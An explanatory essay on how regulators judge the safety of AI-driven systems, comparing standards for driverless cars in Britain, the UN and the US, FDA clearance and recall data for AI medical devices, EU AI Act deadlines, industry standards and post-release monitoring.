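The least demanding common standard is that a system should do better than the average person. A regulator can check this with crash rates, but the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for a higher standard, safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, careful and competent driving is also the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely.

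British workplace law has a third standard, under which employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a miner's death, this has meant taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a sensor would prevent one death every ten years, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor's benefit is worth £200,000 a year. A company would have to fit it at a cost of £100,000 a year, and probably at £300,000, but not at £20 million. Because the standard doesn't depend on how safely people perform the same task, it can require further precautions in a car that is already safer than any driver, and it becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper.

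The fourth standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which appears in American vehicle law and in new United Nations rules. International standards for road vehicles define an unreasonable risk as, roughly, one that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances, which leaves a lot of discretion to whoever applies the definition.

Waymo's record in autumn 2026 shows how much the four can differ. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but kept entering closed freeway lanes. No regulator issued the verdicts below, and the British standards don't apply in California.

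| Standard | What the decision depends on | Likely verdict on Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Injury crashes per mile | Pass, since the closed-lane incidents hardly change the average |
| Careful and competent driver | What such a driver would do in the same situation | Fail at closed lanes, which a careful driver would not enter |
| Reasonably practicable | Whether an affordable precaution remains | Fail while the cars use freeways without a working remedy, because avoiding freeways costs only longer rides |
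| No unreasonable risk | A judgement about the remaining risk | Arguable, since nobody was hurt but road workers were exposed |

California's regulator in effect decided the question in the last row when it barred the cars from freeways. A fleet that made thousands of passengers safer but put a few hundred road workers in more danger could still pass the average-driver standard, so that standard shouldn't be the only one.

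### How Britain plans to judge a careful driver

In June 2026 the British government published ten draft principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), recounts a long disagreement about how safe these vehicles should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. In a later government consultation, 56 per cent supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39 per cent opposed it.

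Some critics think a careful human is too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired. In the summary of responses that the Department for Transport published with the draft, others pointed out that people expect much more of trains and aircraft than of drivers. Several called the average driver an unambitious benchmark, and some thought "unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. But nobody offered a measurable definition of driving better than "careful and competent". When the department asked for examples, many of the answers were things a careful driver already does.

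The department proposes to require the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. It argues that a higher standard would add to the international requirements, delay the vehicles and so postpone any reduction in road casualties.

The principles mostly describe how vehicles should behave. Vehicles should obey traffic law, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond safely to the emergency services and stay within the limits of their design. One principle rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would help the road workers in the example above. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for cars with automated lane keeping. It would compare them with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

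The Department for Transport reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. A test drive can't establish that level of safety, because a car could behave impeccably for a week in front of an examiner and still fail at one closed lane in 100. An examiner can assume that a person who handles ordinary junctions well also understands traffic cones, but can't assume the same of a learned component.

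The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and nobody can know a vehicle's crash record before it goes into service. These are good reasons not to require a number for the first authorisation, but weaker reasons to leave one out of the later reviews that the Act requires every year. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes. Crashes are rarer in Britain, so gathering enough evidence would take longer there, but a moderately large fleet could probably do so within a few years.

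None of this yet governs a commercial service. The consultation was due to close in September 2026. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence.

### Clearing a medical device because it resembles another

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a device already on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make it less safe or effective or raise new kinds of safety questions. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 took this route. Another 20 used a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and only three went through premarket approval, the strictest procedure.

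Clearance by similarity saves manufacturers from repeating trials for every small variation on a familiar product. It doesn't require a prospective test on patients, so a program that outlines tumours can often qualify with results from stored scans. But showing that a device is similar to an earlier one, its predicate, doesn't provide evidence that was missing for the predicate. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI, and the records of those devices are of little use for predicting how a learned model will fail.

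Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), looked for signs of problems emerging after release by matching 950 AI devices with the FDA's database of product recalls in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate event, and found 182 events involving 60 devices (6.3 per cent). Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function to 44.

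About 43 per cent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share an earlier study found for all 510(k) devices. Manufacturers recalled only 3.4 per cent of the devices in that first year, since the 43 per cent is a share of recall events, not of devices. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new in 2024 and had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall.

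Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Another plausible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people could notice a fault.

A 2026 cohort of 903 devices gives weaker support for the link with clinical evidence. By the end of August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are consistent with anything from a 16 per cent lower rate to one three and a half times as high, so this cohort doesn't establish a link. It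 doesn't refute one either, because its interval overlaps widely with the other study's. The two studies also cover largely the same devices, so they aren't independent tests.

Recalls are a poor measure of how often a model is wrong. Some AI devices were recalled for a cracked probe handle, a short battery life or scanner noise that could damage hearing. Meanwhile, a program that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because each hospital sees only a few of the misses and may blame the radiologist. A randomised trial or a check against later diagnoses would be much better evidence of whether clinical validation works.

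### Approving changes before they happen

A manufacturer that retrains a model may need a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which gives it a reason to leave a flawed model alone. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application.

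Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer writing such a plan describes each intended change, sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining and testing the model, and assesses the benefits and risks. For an eye-screening program, the plan might allow retraining for a new camera. The protocol could require 2,000 images from that camera, graded by specialists, and forbid the update if the new version found fewer cases of disease than the old one. The plan couldn't let the program start looking for a different disease, because that would be a new use.

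The law also limits how far small changes can accumulate. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan. But advance approval works only for changes somebody foresaw, and the test in the plan can become outdated. If the test's 2,000 images come from two clinics, an update that does worse in a third can still pass.

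### Driverless cars under international and American rules

The United Nations has taken a similar approach to cars, giving more weight to the company's processes than to a single examination. In June 2026 its vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and monitor its performance after release. They must also submit a safety case. In a session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official explained that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

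The vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, so the rules combine two of the four standards. Relying on processes makes sense for a system that no fixed set of tests can cover, but it also means that two national authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

The regulation was still not in force in early December, although UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States isn't a party to the treaty behind the regulation. It voted for a parallel set of global technical rules, but would need its own rules to put them into effect.

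American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, most of which concern parts such as brakes and seat belts. No federal standard covers how well a computer drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on one in March 2026. The agency plans to start by asking the public how to assess computer-driven vehicles, according to an entry on the regulatory agenda of the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA has also withdrawn a voluntary evaluation programme proposed in January 2025, according to the law firm Sidley.

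By law, a federal standard must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to check that their vehicles meet it. This protects them from arbitrary decisions, but fixed tests are a poor way to assess a learned component. A company can train its cars on the published scenarios until they pass, even if they still handle other scenarios badly. NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing the rules for generating scenarios and varying the details in each test.

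In July 2026 the government also directly urged companies to stop their self-driving cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, and called a vehicle that can't deal with first responders "a danger to the general public", Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports. A fleet could obstruct ambulances every week without crashing, so an average crash rate would not reveal this failing either.

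Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals often need an exemption from the existing standards, which gives NHTSA more control over them. It used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. Now it can first permit, for example, driving in a small area at low speed, then change the terms as the system improves or problems appear. This is a sensible way to deal with changing software, but it doesn't apply to cars with ordinary controls, such as Waymo's current taxis.

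### What American crash reports can't show

For most driverless cars, then, federal oversight depends heavily on crash reports. NHTSA received 517 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. The reporting system is designed to find defects, and it has been useful for that. By July 2026, following up on crash reports, including those for driver-assistance systems, had helped NHTSA open seven investigations and had prompted seven recalls.

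The 517 reports don't show whether the cars are getting safer, because nobody can turn them into a rate without mileage from every company. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said that the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". For their own comparison, the institute's researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. They judged only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes on public roads serious enough for an ordinary driver to report.

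NHTSA changed the rules in June 2025, which ended much of the duplication and brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. The missing mileage is a simpler and more important problem. Every operator knows how far its cars drive, so a requirement to report monthly mileage by city, software version and whether a supervisor was present would add little work. Regulators could then see within months whether a new version crashes more often than the last.

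### Aviation and the EU's AI Act

European aviation rules for machine learning are also unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal in November 2025. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the agency planned a second for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. A September 2026 conference paper by EASA (2026) lists the first proposal and a June draft of new guidance, but not the second proposal.

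EASA wants the amount of evidence to match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. If someone independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may not need formal approval. Otherwise, its developer has to qualify it to a level that matches the risk. This is a good principle, but the checks must include predictions that nothing is wrong. A mechanic can inspect an aircraft part that software predicts will fail, but may not look at one it wrongly predicts is healthy, so checking only the warnings misses the more dangerous errors.

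The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, will add requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Full high-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed stand-alone uses, including some in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

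Medical devices are in the second group, as the National Law Review notes, and until then they remain under Europe's ordinary device rules. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own sectors' laws. The July amendment moved machinery to the same arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the European Commission must write equivalent protections into the machinery rules.

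Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares manufacturers from reassessing every old product, but it gives companies a reason to release a product in July 2028 instead of September and then avoid major improvements.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, a category that helps determine which systems are high-risk. The AI must have a safety purpose, and the provider decides its purpose. Software sold only to make lift maintenance cheaper would probably fall outside the definition, even if the building's staff came to rely on it to find dangerous faults. Regulators would do better to consider how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it.

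### Technical standards for driverless cars

Companies can use voluntary standards to decide what evidence to collect while the law catches up. Three are especially relevant to driverless cars.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't see through glare. Engineers must search for dangerous scenarios and show that the vehicle meets a criterion for acceptable risk, which the standard leaves them to choose and justify.

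ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to the learned parts of a road vehicle. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the collection and checking of data, the safety argument, and monitoring in use. UL 4600, an American standard drafted largely by Phil Koopman, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many hazards and topics that the case must address, and requires independent assessment and indicators that show after release whether the argument still holds. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a particular technology.

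A company can therefore follow all three and still choose a weak criterion for acceptable risk. Their main value is that they require the company to write its criterion down, so that an assessor can challenge it. A regulator that relied on them would still have to decide which criterion to accept.

### Finding problems after release

The prostate-cancer tool mentioned earlier, which examines images of tissue, best shows why approval can't be the last decision. Only clinical use revealed that it might mark too little of a cancer it had correctly reported.

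Suppose a tissue sample is 12 millimetres long, with cancer in six of them, and the tool marks only two. A test of whether the tool found the cancer would count this as a success. But a doctor who relies on the marking would think that cancer fills 17 per cent of the sample instead of 50, and the extent of a cancer can affect the choice of treatment. A runtime monitor that checked the tool against its original requirements could not have caught this, because the requirements were incomplete, so the developers needed to hear from the people using the tool.

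Hospitals also have to watch for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how well the model handles them. Detecting it from confirmed mistakes is slow. If a program's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, a hospital needs the outcomes of about 70 cancers to have a good chance of noticing. At ten cancers a month, that takes seven months, plus the time for missed cancers to come to light.

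The number of alerts can reveal a change sooner. If a program normally flags 100 of 2,000 scans a month, chance alone will rarely push the number above 120, so a rise to 140 should stand out in the first month. The rise could mean that the model has got worse, that the hospital has a new scanner, or that more patients are ill. Staff have to investigate to find the cause, which is harder for a small clinic with no one trained to do it.

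Reports from users are another, incomplete source of evidence. The FDA had received 489 adverse event reports for the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023. These reports concerned only 36 devices and included 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers later recalled 14 of those 36 devices, compared with 26 of the other 655, so reports do seem to help identify products with problems. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence that a device is safe, because a doctor who overlooks a tumour may never learn that the software overlooked it too.

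For cars, several respondents to the Department for Transport wanted companies to report near misses as well as crashes. Near-miss reports would have been useful for closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions. Companies and regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss, because otherwise the company that reported most openly would seem the most dangerous.

When monitoring finds a fault, the manufacturer can restrict the product, update it or withdraw it. Restricting it is usually fastest, because a company can keep its cars off a type of road the same day. Completing a recall can take years. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events for AI medical devices were still open when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. An open recall means that the FDA has not formally closed the matter, though hospitals may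 already have stopped using the faulty product.

### Delay or early release

Delay can cost lives too. If a car would prevent crashes, every month of extra testing leaves people to crash in the old way. The harm from releasing a bad system depends on how much worse it is, how widely people use it and how soon someone stops it:

extra harm = extra crashes per mile × miles per month × months until someone acts

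Waymo's comparison uses a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. A hypothetical car that is 20 per cent worse would have about 0.75 more per million miles. If a fleet of these cars drove 80 million miles a month and regulators took six months to react, there would be about 360 extra injury crashes. A fleet one-tenth the size would cause about 36, and the 48 million miles it drove in those six months would be enough to distinguish a car that is 20 per cent worse than human drivers from one that is 20 per cent better.

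But if the car is 20 per cent better, limiting the fleet to one-tenth of its size allows about 325 injury crashes over the same six months that full release would have prevented. On these figures alone, full release would be the right choice whenever the car is more likely to be better than worse. There is still reason to start small, because the most a good car can do is prevent every crash, while a bad one could be several times as dangerous as a human driver. A serious failure can also set back the whole technology, as when Cruise took all its driverless taxis off the road after one crash.

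If faster monitoring let regulators react in one month instead of six, they could allow a fleet six times as large for the same potential harm. Better crash reporting would therefore help companies that want to expand as well as other road users.

In medicine the balance depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Waiting for a trial harms patients less where a radiologist already reads every scan than where there is no eye specialist at all. Lee and colleagues propose either testing devices prospectively before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. An expiring clearance seems better for a device that meets an urgent need, because patients can benefit while the manufacturer gathers the data. But by the expiry date hospitals may have come to rely on the device and will press for an extension, so the FDA would have to be willing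 to refuse.
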